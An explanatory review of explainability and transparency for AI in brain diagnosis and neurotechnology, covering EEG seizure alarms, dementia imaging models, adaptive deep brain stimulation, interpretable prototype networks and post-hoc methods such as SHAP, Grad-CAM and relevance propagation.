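# Explainability and transparency requirements for AI in brain diagnosis and cognitive enhancement

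## What the systems decide and what it means to explain them

Hospitals, device makers and consumer companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret brain signals, and sometimes to act on them. An explainability requirement, which may appear in a law, an ethics guideline or a hospital's own rules, means that people must be able to understand how such a system gets from its input to its output. A transparency requirement means that the maker must disclose facts about the system, such as the data behind it and its test results. People disagree about how much explainability and transparency a brain device needs, and the answer depends a good deal on what the device does.

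### Four systems and what rides on them

When a patient in intensive care does not wake up properly, doctors may order electroencephalography (EEG) to check for seizures, which can go on without visible convulsions. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes, usually on the scalp. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 20% of severely ill patients who have an EEG for this reason have seizures, and that each further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death. The team built a model, ProtoPMed-EEG, that sorts these recordings into six patterns.

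Ceribell's Clarity has a simpler output. It uses a ten-electrode headband and raises an alarm for electrographic status epilepticus, meaning seizure activity on the EEG that lasts ten minutes without a break or totals at least 12 minutes in an hour. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), written in part by Ceribell employees, states that a false alarm can lead doctors to escalate treatment harmfully, while a missed case can result in seizures that no longer respond to drugs, a longer hospital stay and avoidable brain injury.

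Leming and Im (2025), in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, trained a dementia model on 183,018 brain images from 11,015 patients of Massachusetts General Hospital. It takes up to 14 images of one patient, mostly magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, along with age, sex and ethnicity, and gives a likelihood for each of several conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia and Lewy body dementia. The doctor has to decide which of these, if any, the patient has. The model is a research system, and its developers have not yet studied how it affects radiologists' decisions.

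Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending current through electrodes that surgeons place in brain regions involved in movement. Conventional stimulators deliver the current continuously. A closed-loop (or adaptive) stimulator adjusts the current in response to the brain activity it measures, and Medtronic (2025) announced US approval of what it called the world's first such system for Parkinson's. In *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) describe how the device decides when to raise or lower the current. The implant measures beta oscillations, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to strengthen as the patient becomes slow and stiff. With a single threshold, the current increases once beta crosses it. Single-threshold devices re-estimate the signal every 100 milliseconds and mostly respond 200 to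 500 milliseconds after a crossing, according to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson’s disease?*. With two thresholds, the current rises when beta is above the upper one, falls when beta is below the lower one and holds steady in between, with updates every few minutes. Clinicians set the thresholds for each patient. Today's controllers are therefore short rules rather than learned models, though Koeglsperger and colleagues list AI-driven control among the field's longer-term goals.

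A final hypothetical example is a headset sold to healthy people as a concentration aid. It records EEG from the forehead, turns it into an attention score and plays a tone when the score drops. This is cognitive enhancement, the use of a device or other means to improve memory, attention or other mental performance in people who are not ill. The only decision is when to play the tone, and no doctor is involved.

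A use is decision-critical to the extent that an error does severe harm, the harm is irreversible, there is little time to check the output, and no person can intervene before the output is acted on. Few uses have all four features. The EEG alarm concerns severe and sometimes permanent injury, and there is little time to check it, but a doctor can look at the trace before giving a drug, provided someone who can read it is on duty, which is often a problem. A wrong dementia label can also do serious harm, but there is time for further tests or another appointment in six months. Nobody can review a stimulator adjustment that takes half a second, but the effects of stimulation mostly last only while the current is on, and clinicians can return the device to constant stimulation. A badly timed tone from the headset does its owner very little harm. Errors would matter more if the headset delivered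 current to the brain, or if its owner used the score to judge whether to drive.

### How researchers score a model

Alsherbini and colleagues ran Clarity on 604 hospital recordings that five to seven EEG experts had also read, and treated the experts' majority opinion as correct.

| | Experts: status epilepticus | Experts: no status epilepticus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 36 | 43 |
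| No alarm | 1 | 560 | 561 |
| Total | 8 | 596 | 604 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the algorithm catches, here 7 / (7 + 1) = 87.5%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 560 / (560 + 36), or about 94%. Only 7 of the 43 alarms (16%) were right by the experts' standard, because when a condition is rare, even a small error rate across 596 recordings produces more false alarms than there are cases to find. Alsherbini and colleagues add that 34 of the 36 false alarms came from recordings with some other abnormality, such as brief seizures or slowing. The sensitivity figure rests on only eight recordings, so one more miss would have cut it to 75%.

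Most models produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC). It equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table above contains 8 × 596 = 4,768 pairs of a case and a non-case, and the AUROC would be the share of those pairs in which the case had the higher score. On patients from outside the training hospital, Leming and Im's model reached 0.82 for Pick's disease, a rare dementia, and 0.94 for mild cognitive impairment, but it did little better than chance for epilepsy and multiple sclerosis. The AUROC alone is not enough to calculate how many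 false alarms a ward will face, because that depends on the threshold and on how common the condition is.

### Why the right answer is hard to come by

All of these figures compare a model's output with a label, and in neurology the label is often doubtful.

Part of the trouble is that the recorded signals are imperfect. Scalp electrodes pick up activity deep in the brain poorly. A first routine EEG detects epileptiform discharges, the abnormal bursts that point to epilepsy, only 40 to 50% of the time, and 24 hours of monitoring raises that to 70 or 80%, according to *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* (Wang, Yuan and Jing, 2025). A normal recording therefore cannot rule epilepsy out. Implanted electrodes sit closer to the source, but traces of the heartbeat and of movement leak into the beta band and can wrongly trigger or suppress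 adaptive stimulation. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports this problem in a group of only eight patients. Even a clean beta signal accounts for only roughly 17 to 20% of the variation in the severity of movement symptoms across patients, though Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that the device relies on changes within one patient, which is a different relationship.

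Experts also disagree about what a recording shows. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), 30 specialists sorted 50,697 ten-second stretches of EEG into six categories. Pairs of specialists agreed 52% of the time, which is 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Most of the variation came from differences in the specialists' thresholds for identifying a pattern, and little from differences in skill. Alsherbini and colleagues found between 4 and 18 cases of status epilepticus in the same 604 recordings, depending on which three experts they used to define the correct answer.

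*Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result, with 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus across 1,528 recordings. This is probably compatible with the less encouraging studies, because readers agree easily about the many recordings that show neither condition. In Alsherbini and colleagues' set, at least 80% of the reviewers agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only 2 of those 582 were cases of status epilepticus.

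The most direct way to check a dementia diagnosis is to examine the brain under a microscope after death. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared 455 autopsies with the diagnoses doctors had made while the patients were alive. For Alzheimer's disease, the doctors' sensitivity was 77% and their specificity 90%. For corticobasal degeneration, a rarer disease, sensitivity was 35%. These figures somewhat overstate doctors' accuracy, because a patient with several successive diagnoses counted as correctly diagnosed if any one of them was right. But the autopsies stop in 2017, before many clinics had molecular tests, and the review *Alzheimer's disease* reports that spinal fluid, blood and positron emission tomography (PET) markers have since made diagnosis much more specific.

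Alzheimer's is harder to diagnose early. At the mildest stage examined in *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes*, diagnosis had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 56%, only slightly better than chance. Doctors can also miss a disease entirely. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* reports that of 1,020 people whose autopsies showed Lewy bodies (abnormal protein clumps) throughout the cortex, only 41% had been diagnosed with Lewy body dementia in life. Autopsies can also show pathology in people who had no symptoms a doctor could see. In *Ante-mortem cognitive trajectories associated with Aβ and tau biomarker profiles*, 37% of the people who had both of the proteins typical of Alzheimer's at autopsy had seemed cognitively normal at their last visit.

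Leming and Im took their labels from diagnosis codes in hospital records, and they call these imperfect. A model trained on such codes may learn the habits of the doctors who entered them as well as the signs of the disease, and testing it on more codes of the same kind would not reveal this. This is one reason people want to see how a model reaches its output rather than only check its score.

### What counts as an explanation

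A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex, proprietary or both. An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. The two-threshold stimulator is interpretable, since a clinician who knows the thresholds and the beta reading knows why the current rose. Large neural networks usually are not, though some researchers design interpretable ones. The model in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025), for instance, detects epileptic spikes by comparing a recording with others.

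A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. Often it is a feature attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, so a neurologist might see which EEG channels contributed most to the word "seizure". *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* (Martelli, Colella and colleagues, 2026) explains that some post-hoc methods need access to the model's internal parameters, while others use only its inputs and outputs. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. An interpretable model has full fidelity because the explanation is the computation, but a post-hoc explanation may not. *Advances in explainable analysis methods for cognitive and computational neuroscience* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that an explanation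 can look plausible and still be unfaithful.

Fidelity matters most when a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on the disease. For example, memory clinics commonly order PET scans, so the presence of one in a patient's file suggests memory trouble, whatever the scan shows. Leming and Im trained their model to ignore the type of scan, then mapped its attention and found it concentrated on structures deep in the brain, including the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's. That is somewhat reassuring, but the maps also favoured the left side of the brain for dementia in general and the right side for Alzheimer's, and Leming and Im could not tell whether the cause was biology or an imbalance in the data.

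Transparency means disclosing a system's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits. It is separate from interpretability. A company can keep an interpretable model secret. It can also publish all of this information about a black box, and doctors still wouldn't know why the system classified a particular patient's scan as Lewy body dementia.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed explicability as an ethical principle in 2018 in *AI4People*, a framework for the ethics of AI. Earlier documents had included calls for transparency, accountability or intelligibility. Floridi and colleagues combined these into one principle with two parts, explaining how a system works and identifying who is responsible for the way it works. They added it to the four established principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice.

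The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation in December 2018. The final version, published in April 2019, names four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination*, 2019). The guidelines treat transparency as a practical requirement "closely linked with the principle of explicability" (quoted in PANELFIT's *Transparency*) that covers the data, the system and the business model.

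Writers on medicine have since broadened the term "explicability". *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes it as an umbrella term, within which some authors distinguish levels from plain disclosure up to explainability. A hospital could therefore claim to honour explicability at any of these levels, though they would give its doctors very different things. The principle may also set a higher standard for machines than for people. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* finds no fundamental difference between the opacity of AI and that of human thinking, except that a colleague can give reasons when asked.

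### Four positions

Some researchers argue that developers should use only interpretable models where an error could cause grave harm. Others would use the most accurate model, however complex, and add post-hoc explanations of its outputs. A third group cares less about explanation and wants evidence, from trials and continued monitoring, that the system works. Still others argue that the right explanation depends on who needs it, so a neurologist, a nurse and a patient should each get a different one.

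Much of the disagreement is about facts. There is little reason to use black-box models if interpretable ones are as accurate. If interpretable models are less accurate, someone has to decide how many missed diagnoses an explanation is worth. Post-hoc explanations are useful only if they show what the model really uses, and any explanation given to clinicians should improve their decisions, which researchers can test. Some critics add that opaque clinical AI is a security risk. The headset raises a less factual question, which is whether a healthy buyer with no doctor to consult should get more explanation than a patient or less.

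## The case for models that are interpretable by construction

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that where errors do grave harm, developers should build only interpretable models, which people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that no post-hoc explanation can match its model completely, because one that did would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to doubt the explanation in every case.

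### Rudin's argument and its limits

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race could have improved ProPublica's formula even if COMPAS never used it. A doctor could similarly believe that a dementia model relies on the size of the hippocampus when it mainly uses age, because the hippocampus shrinks as people get older.

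Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over an image, and Rudin shows one network whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Similarly, an EEG map that highlights the left temporal electrodes does not show why the model classified the activity there as a seizure and not something milder.

Doctors also have information that the model lacks. Suppose a neurologist learns that a patient stopped taking seizure medication yesterday. If the model is readable, the neurologist can check whether medication is among the inputs and adjust the risk if it isn't, rather than guessing whether a black box has accounted for it. Rudin describes judges in this position, since the recidivism model COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and many judges may not know that.

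Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and argues that accurate ones might be common because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. The larger that group of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin accepts that the search can take hard computation and a lot of experts' time.

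The rule she proposes is milder than her title, since it would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. A hospital could still buy a black box that outperformed every interpretable model. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also exempts low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, and outputs that people can check and correct afterwards, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan. These exemptions would probably cover the concentration headset, but they would not cover an EEG alarm on a ward where nobody is trained to read the trace.

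The argument from fidelity shows that post-hoc explanations are imperfect, but they may still be useful. Rudin herself mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which refers to the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. She writes that either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this shortcut.

### From a points score to a prototype network

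The simplest interpretable models are point-based scores that a doctor can add up by hand. Intensive care units use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of seizures. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists its six items.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief runs of fast rhythmic waves, under ten seconds long | 2 |
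| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |

A score of 0 means a seizure risk below 5%, a score of 1 about 12%, and a score of 2 or more above 25%. The recommended monitoring time rises with the score, from 1 to 12 to 24 hours.

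A computer chose these points. The algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches for the whole-number points that minimise

average error on the training data + λ × number of items in the score,

where λ sets how much extra error the developer will accept to have one item fewer. The search is difficult because the points must be whole numbers. An easier method is to fit an ordinary statistical model and round its weights, but Rudin and colleagues show how this can fail. Weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and a string of other small values become 5, 6 and a row of zeros, and the many small signals that rounding deletes may have mattered together.

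Hsiao and colleagues applied the score to routine EEGs from a medical intensive care unit in Taiwan. No recording that scored 0 was followed by a seizure within 24 hours, compared with 12% of those that scored 1 and all five that scored 4 or more. The results are encouraging, although a history of seizures accounted for far more of the points than any EEG finding did. The score also depends on trained readers to spot the patterns, and they often disagree about them.

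An explainable boosting machine can handle more variables, and they need not be yes-or-no items. It belongs to a family called generalized additive models, which calculate risk as a sum:

total = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(memory test) + f₃(hippocampal volume) + …

Each f is a curve that the model learns from data by combining many small decision trees. A doctor can plot the curve for age and see how much each year adds. Some versions include terms for pairs of variables, which a heat map can display. Rudin and colleagues describe a model of this kind in which patients with asthma appeared to do better than those without it. Doctors had probably given asthma patients better care because they knew these patients were at higher risk. Anyone reading the model could see the odd result and question it before using the model to decide who needed treatment.

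Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. More than 33% of patients with it develop Alzheimer's within five or more years, according to *Explainable Machine Learning with Pairwise Interactions for Predicting Conversion*. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes an explainable boosting machine that used MRI measurements and cognitive test scores to predict which of 1,042 such patients would develop the disease within five years, with an AUROC of 0.92.

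Neither kind of model suits raw signals well, because a single pixel or EEG voltage reading means nothing alone and so can't sensibly be an item in a sum. For these data, Rudin's group uses prototype networks, which classify a new case by comparing it with stored examples. In Rudin's example, a network identifies the bird in a photograph as a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how closely its head and throat resemble those of stored sparrows.

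### How ProtoPMed-EEG reads a recording

ProtoPMed-EEG, the intensive care model from Barnett and colleagues, applies this method to whole EEG samples. Its six categories are seizures, two kinds of periodic discharge (sharp waves that recur at regular intervals), two kinds of rhythmic delta activity (repeating slow waves), and "other", which includes normal recordings. The model classes the discharges and slow waves as "lateralized" if they appear on one side of the brain and "generalized" if they appear on both.

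The model takes in 50 seconds of EEG. A neural network called the feature extractor divides this into five ten-second pieces and turns each piece into 255 numbers, for a total of 1,275. No single number means anything a neurologist would recognise, but training makes the numbers similar for recordings of the same pattern.

The model then compares the new list with 45 stored lists, its prototypes. Each prototype corresponds to a real EEG sample that at least 20 experts had labelled, so a clinician can call up the original trace. To make the comparison, the model treats each list as an arrow in a space of 1,275 dimensions and measures the angle θ between two arrows. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the similarity is the cosine of that angle:

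similarity = cos θ = (f · p) / (‖f‖ ‖p‖),

where f is the new recording's list and p is the prototype's. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Each prototype also has a weight for each of the six categories. The model multiplies similarity by weight, adds the results for all 45 prototypes, and converts the six totals into probabilities. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, shows a recording that the model classed as lateralized periodic discharges. The closest prototype had a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430, so it added 0.392 to that category's total. The third closest had a similarity of only 0.760 but added more, 0.417, because its weight was 0.548. The screen displays the three nearest prototypes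 with these figures, as an explanation of the form "this EEG looks like that EEG".

Thirty of the prototypes are single-class, five for each category. Each starts training with a weight of +1 for its own category and −1 for the other five. The remaining 15 are dual-class, one for every pair of categories, and start with +1 for both categories. Barnett and colleagues added these because many recordings fall between two patterns. When they tried a training method that pushes categories far apart, the results got much worse.

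Dual-class prototypes could also help with treatment. Lateralized periodic discharges that recur twice a second are more dangerous than those that recur once a second. Barnett and colleagues report that the slower discharges typically match single-class prototypes, while those that match a prototype halfway to seizure tend to be faster or otherwise more seizure-like. Unlike the label alone, such a match could give a doctor reason to consider stronger drugs.

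### Accuracy against the black box

Barnett and colleagues trained and tested the model on 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The samples were labelled by 124 raters, and the majority vote counted as the correct answer. The team compared the model with SPaRCNet, a black-box model for the same task. For the last column of the table, they repeatedly drew a new random set of patients from the test group and checked which model did better.

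| Pattern | ProtoPMed-EEG AUROC | SPaRCNet AUROC | Draws in which ProtoPMed-EEG led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 70% |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 0.93 | 0.90 | 96% |
| Generalized periodic discharges | 0.96 | 0.94 | 77% |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 60% |
| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | 0.93 | 0.92 | 88% |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 62% |
| Weighted average | 0.91 | 0.89 | 77% |

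The interpretable model, ProtoPMed-EEG, led on average AUROC in 77% of draws by patient, which could easily be chance. The paper calls the model significantly better, and it led in every draw when the team drew individual samples instead. But the 35,740 test samples came from only 761 patients, and samples from one patient tend to resemble each other. Drawing by patient allows for this. The evidence is stronger on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the model's positive calls are right. ProtoPMed-EEG led on that measure in 94% of draws by patient.

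The comparison was also uneven. ProtoPMed-EEG uses 50 seconds of recording and SPaRCNet uses ten, so the extra context might account for some of the difference. More importantly, ProtoPMed-EEG's feature extractor is SPaRCNet without its final layer, and training began from SPaRCNet's weights. The study therefore shows that developers can turn this black box into a prototype network without losing accuracy, but not that they could have reached the same accuracy without building the black box first.

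The average AUROC was 0.85 on 1,500 samples from 327 patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital, also in Boston, compared with 0.91 at the original hospital. Some decline is normal when a model moves to a new hospital. The mix of cases was also very different, with "other" making up 60% of samples instead of 22%, and a separate group of ten experts labeled them.

### What the eight users gained

Barnett and colleagues then tested whether the model helped people. Eight medical professionals, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, each classified 100 samples twice, two weeks apart. They had the model's help in only one round, some in the first and others in the second, which reduces the effect of practice. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it. Everyone improved, but one user went from 41% to 80% and another only from 56% to 67%.

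This is a large gain, but the study cannot show that interpretability caused it. With the model's help, users saw a matching prototype beside the recording and a bar chart of the model's predictions. Users who ignored the prototype and chose the tallest bar would also have improved if the model was more accurate than they were. The study would have needed another group who saw only the bar chart to separate the two effects. Users averaged 32 seconds per sample with the model and 25 without it, possibly because they studied the prototype, but the times without the model varied so much that the difference is weak evidence of this.

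According to Duke's announcement of the study, *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* (Kingery, 2024), the eight users also outperformed people who had used a similar black box in an earlier study. This comparison is weak evidence because the users and recordings may have differed between the two studies.

The test conditions also favoured a gain. None of the eight participants was an EEG expert, so they had plenty of room to improve. A specialist might gain much less, though non-specialists are among the intended users. The test used samples on which the expert raters largely agreed, with equal numbers from each category. A real ward has many more ambiguous recordings, where a doctor most needs help and the model's answer is most open to doubt. Later research on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions has compared different forms of help more directly.

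### Whether a learned similarity is understandable

ProtoPMed-EEG's explanation has full fidelity in that it shows the similarities and weights the model uses. A clinician can check the multiplication and look at both traces. But the similarities come from the feature extractor, which remains opaque. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician must still infer how much the height or spacing of the waves counted towards a match. Two recordings might score as similar because they contain the same electrical interference, and a clinician could not tell this from the score alone. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully from partly interpretable models, and a prototype network of this kind is only partly interpretable.

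To check the similarity measure, Barnett and colleagues looked at whether the ten nearest neighbours of each test sample shared its majority label. On average 71% did, compared with 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures the figure was only 31%, so most of the recordings the model placed closest to a seizure were not seizures by the experts' vote. Seizures were rare in the test set, which makes a high figure hard to reach, but a doctor relying on "this looks like that" would want to know how low the figure was. In the survey after the user study, one participant wrote that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg", and another wanted a more diverse set of prototypes.

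Experts can also judge the matches directly, as they did in a study of a different task, detecting epileptic spikes in one-second samples. *ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023) described a prototype network for this task, but the network blended all the electrode channels together and so could not show where on the head a match lay. Two years later, the same group published *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, in which four neurologists and a trainee specialist ranked four candidate matches for each of 100 recordings without knowing how the matches had been chosen.

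| Source of the match | Ranked best |
|---|---|
| Prototype network with a fixed set of prototypes | 5.2% |
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4% |
| Nearest neighbour by an existing deep-learning method | 37.0% |
| New model, ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% |

The experts chose the fixed-prototype network's match half as often as a random recording with the same label. Yet this network was more accurate than SpikeNet, the black box it was built from (AUROC 0.866 against 0.844), and its explanations were faithful by design. A faithful explanation can therefore make little sense to the experts who have to use it. This is only indirect evidence about ProtoPMed-EEG, which also relies on a small fixed set of prototypes but deals with longer and more regular patterns.

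ProtoEEG-kNN solves much of the problem by dropping the fixed set. It compares a new recording with all 12,411 training samples and averages the labels of the ten most similar. Its similarity measure includes features that a neurologist would recognise, such as the range of the signal and its mix of frequencies. It also shows how much weight each electrode channel received. Its AUROC was 0.876, higher than that of either earlier network. The model still depends on SpikeNet to extract its features, and the team has not yet tested it on patients from elsewhere.

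Sleep may be an easier field for prototypes, because sleep EEG contains well-documented rhythms that doctors already use to identify each sleep stage. *Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning for explainable and robust multimodal recognition*, a 2026 paper, reports that the prototypes its network learned match these rhythms. A neurologist can compare these prototypes with textbook descriptions, which is a stronger check than visual resemblance.

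Other researchers use learned similarity to find comparable patients. *Toward a Universal Map of EEG* (2025) proposed placing EEG recordings on a map so that doctors could consult the medical reports of patients with nearby recordings. Its 2026 successor, *Between patterns and predictions*, adds a prototype screen on which a clinician can follow a patient's path across the map and open the raw EEG at any point. The developers compared the map with structured reports from past patients, but they regard this as a first step and write that, before any clinical use, researchers would have to test prospectively whether clinicians agree that patients close together on the map are similar.

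## The case for explaining complex models after training

Other researchers would let developers use the most accurate model they can build, even if nobody can interpret it directly, and then apply separate methods to find out what it relies on. Developers would not be limited to interpretable designs, such as a dementia model that is a sum of curves or an EEG model that works through a few dozen prototypes. Shaikh, Jeyabose and Arjunan (2025), in *Deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease*, report that researchers increasingly use post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM and SHAP to highlight the brain regions behind a model's output and compare them with the known pathology.

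These methods have two main uses. Developers can use them to find errors, such as a model that recognises the scanner instead of the disease. Scientists can use them to make discoveries, since a model trained on enough data may have picked up a sign of disease that nobody had noticed. Rudin objects that if explanations are wrong in 10% of cases, a doctor has reason to doubt all of them. This objection has less force here, because a researcher can treat an explanation as a lead and test it with an experiment, while a doctor may have to act on it straight away. If the lead is wrong, the researcher loses some time but no patient is harmed.

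### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In a medical model, the players are the inputs and the gain is the change in predicted risk.

Suppose a model predicts dementia from hippocampal volume and EEG slowing, a shift towards slower brain rhythms. These are the figures for one imaginary patient.

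| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 0.20 |
| Hippocampal volume only | 0.50 |
| EEG slowing only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Together the inputs raise the risk by 0.60, but the share that belongs to each depends on which comes first. If the model learns the volume first, the volume adds 0.30 and the slowing then adds another 0.30. If it learns about the slowing first, the slowing adds only 0.10 and the volume then adds 0.50. An input's Shapley value is its average over the two orders:

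hippocampal volume: (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40

EEG slowing: (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20

Shapley values always sum to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, which here is 0.60. On their own, the inputs would add 0.30 and 0.10, for a total of 0.40. The other 0.20 appears only when both signs are present, and the method splits it equally between them, so a neurologist who sees only "0.40 and 0.20" cannot tell that the combination mattered.

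With n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The calculation needs a prediction for every possible group of inputs. Two inputs form four groups, counting the empty one, and 20 inputs form 1,048,576. A brain scan has millions of points, so software estimates the values from a sample of groups or treats each brain region as one input.

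It is also unclear how to compute a prediction without the volume of the hippocampus, since most models cannot run with an input missing. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other patients and average the predictions. When inputs are related, this can produce unrealistic patients, such as a 55-year-old with the hippocampus of a typical 90-year-old, and the model's predictions for them may mean little.

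### How heatmaps work

For scans, researchers more often use heatmaps. Most of the models they apply them to are convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input and produces maps of where each filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last of these layers:

1. The network processes the scan and gives a score for, say, Alzheimer's disease.
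2. The software calculates how much that score would change if the values in each map rose slightly. The average for a map is its weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets anything negative to zero.
4. It enlarges the sum to the size of the scan and lays it over the image in colour.

The heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is a map and αₖ is its weight. The last layer's maps are much smaller than the scan, so the heatmap is blurred and may highlight the temporal lobe without outlining the hippocampus inside it.

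Layer-wise relevance propagation gives a finer picture because it works back through the whole network:

1. The software starts with the output score, which it calls relevance.
2. It divides the relevance among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed.
3. It repeats this, layer by layer, until every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) has a share.

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received a signal of 3 from one earlier unit and 1 from another. The earlier units get relevances of 0.45 and 0.15, in proportion to their signals. A common version of the method counts only positive contributions, so the heatmap shows evidence for the output but not against it.

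### What a network learned from stripped scans

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used this version to study a routine step in dementia research. Before training, researchers often run software that erases the skull and other tissue around the brain from the scans. Earlier studies had found that this improves accuracy, and the team wanted to know why.

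They used 990 MRI scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research database. They kept all of each person's scans in the same set (training, validation or test) so that the network could not score well by recognising individuals.

The team then prepared eight versions of every scan, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. In each set of four, one version was greyscale and the other three were pure black and white, each with a different brightness threshold. A black-and-white scan keeps shapes but loses the texture and contrast of grey and white matter, which Alzheimer's also changes. For each version, the team trained a small network 30 times, using ten random divisions of the data with three random starting points each. They later tested the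 trained networks on 759 scans from Austria. The table gives average accuracy, excluding training runs that failed to converge.

| Version of the scan | Whole head, ADNI | Brain only, ADNI | Whole head, Austria | Brain only, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
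| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On the ADNI scans, stripping the skull raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Removing the texture as well lowered it by two to four points at the lower thresholds but not at the highest. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the volume and shape of the brain are enough for this level of accuracy, and few of their statistical comparisons between the brain-only versions found a significant difference. But each test set had only about 300 scans, many of them repeat scans of the same people, so these comparisons could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

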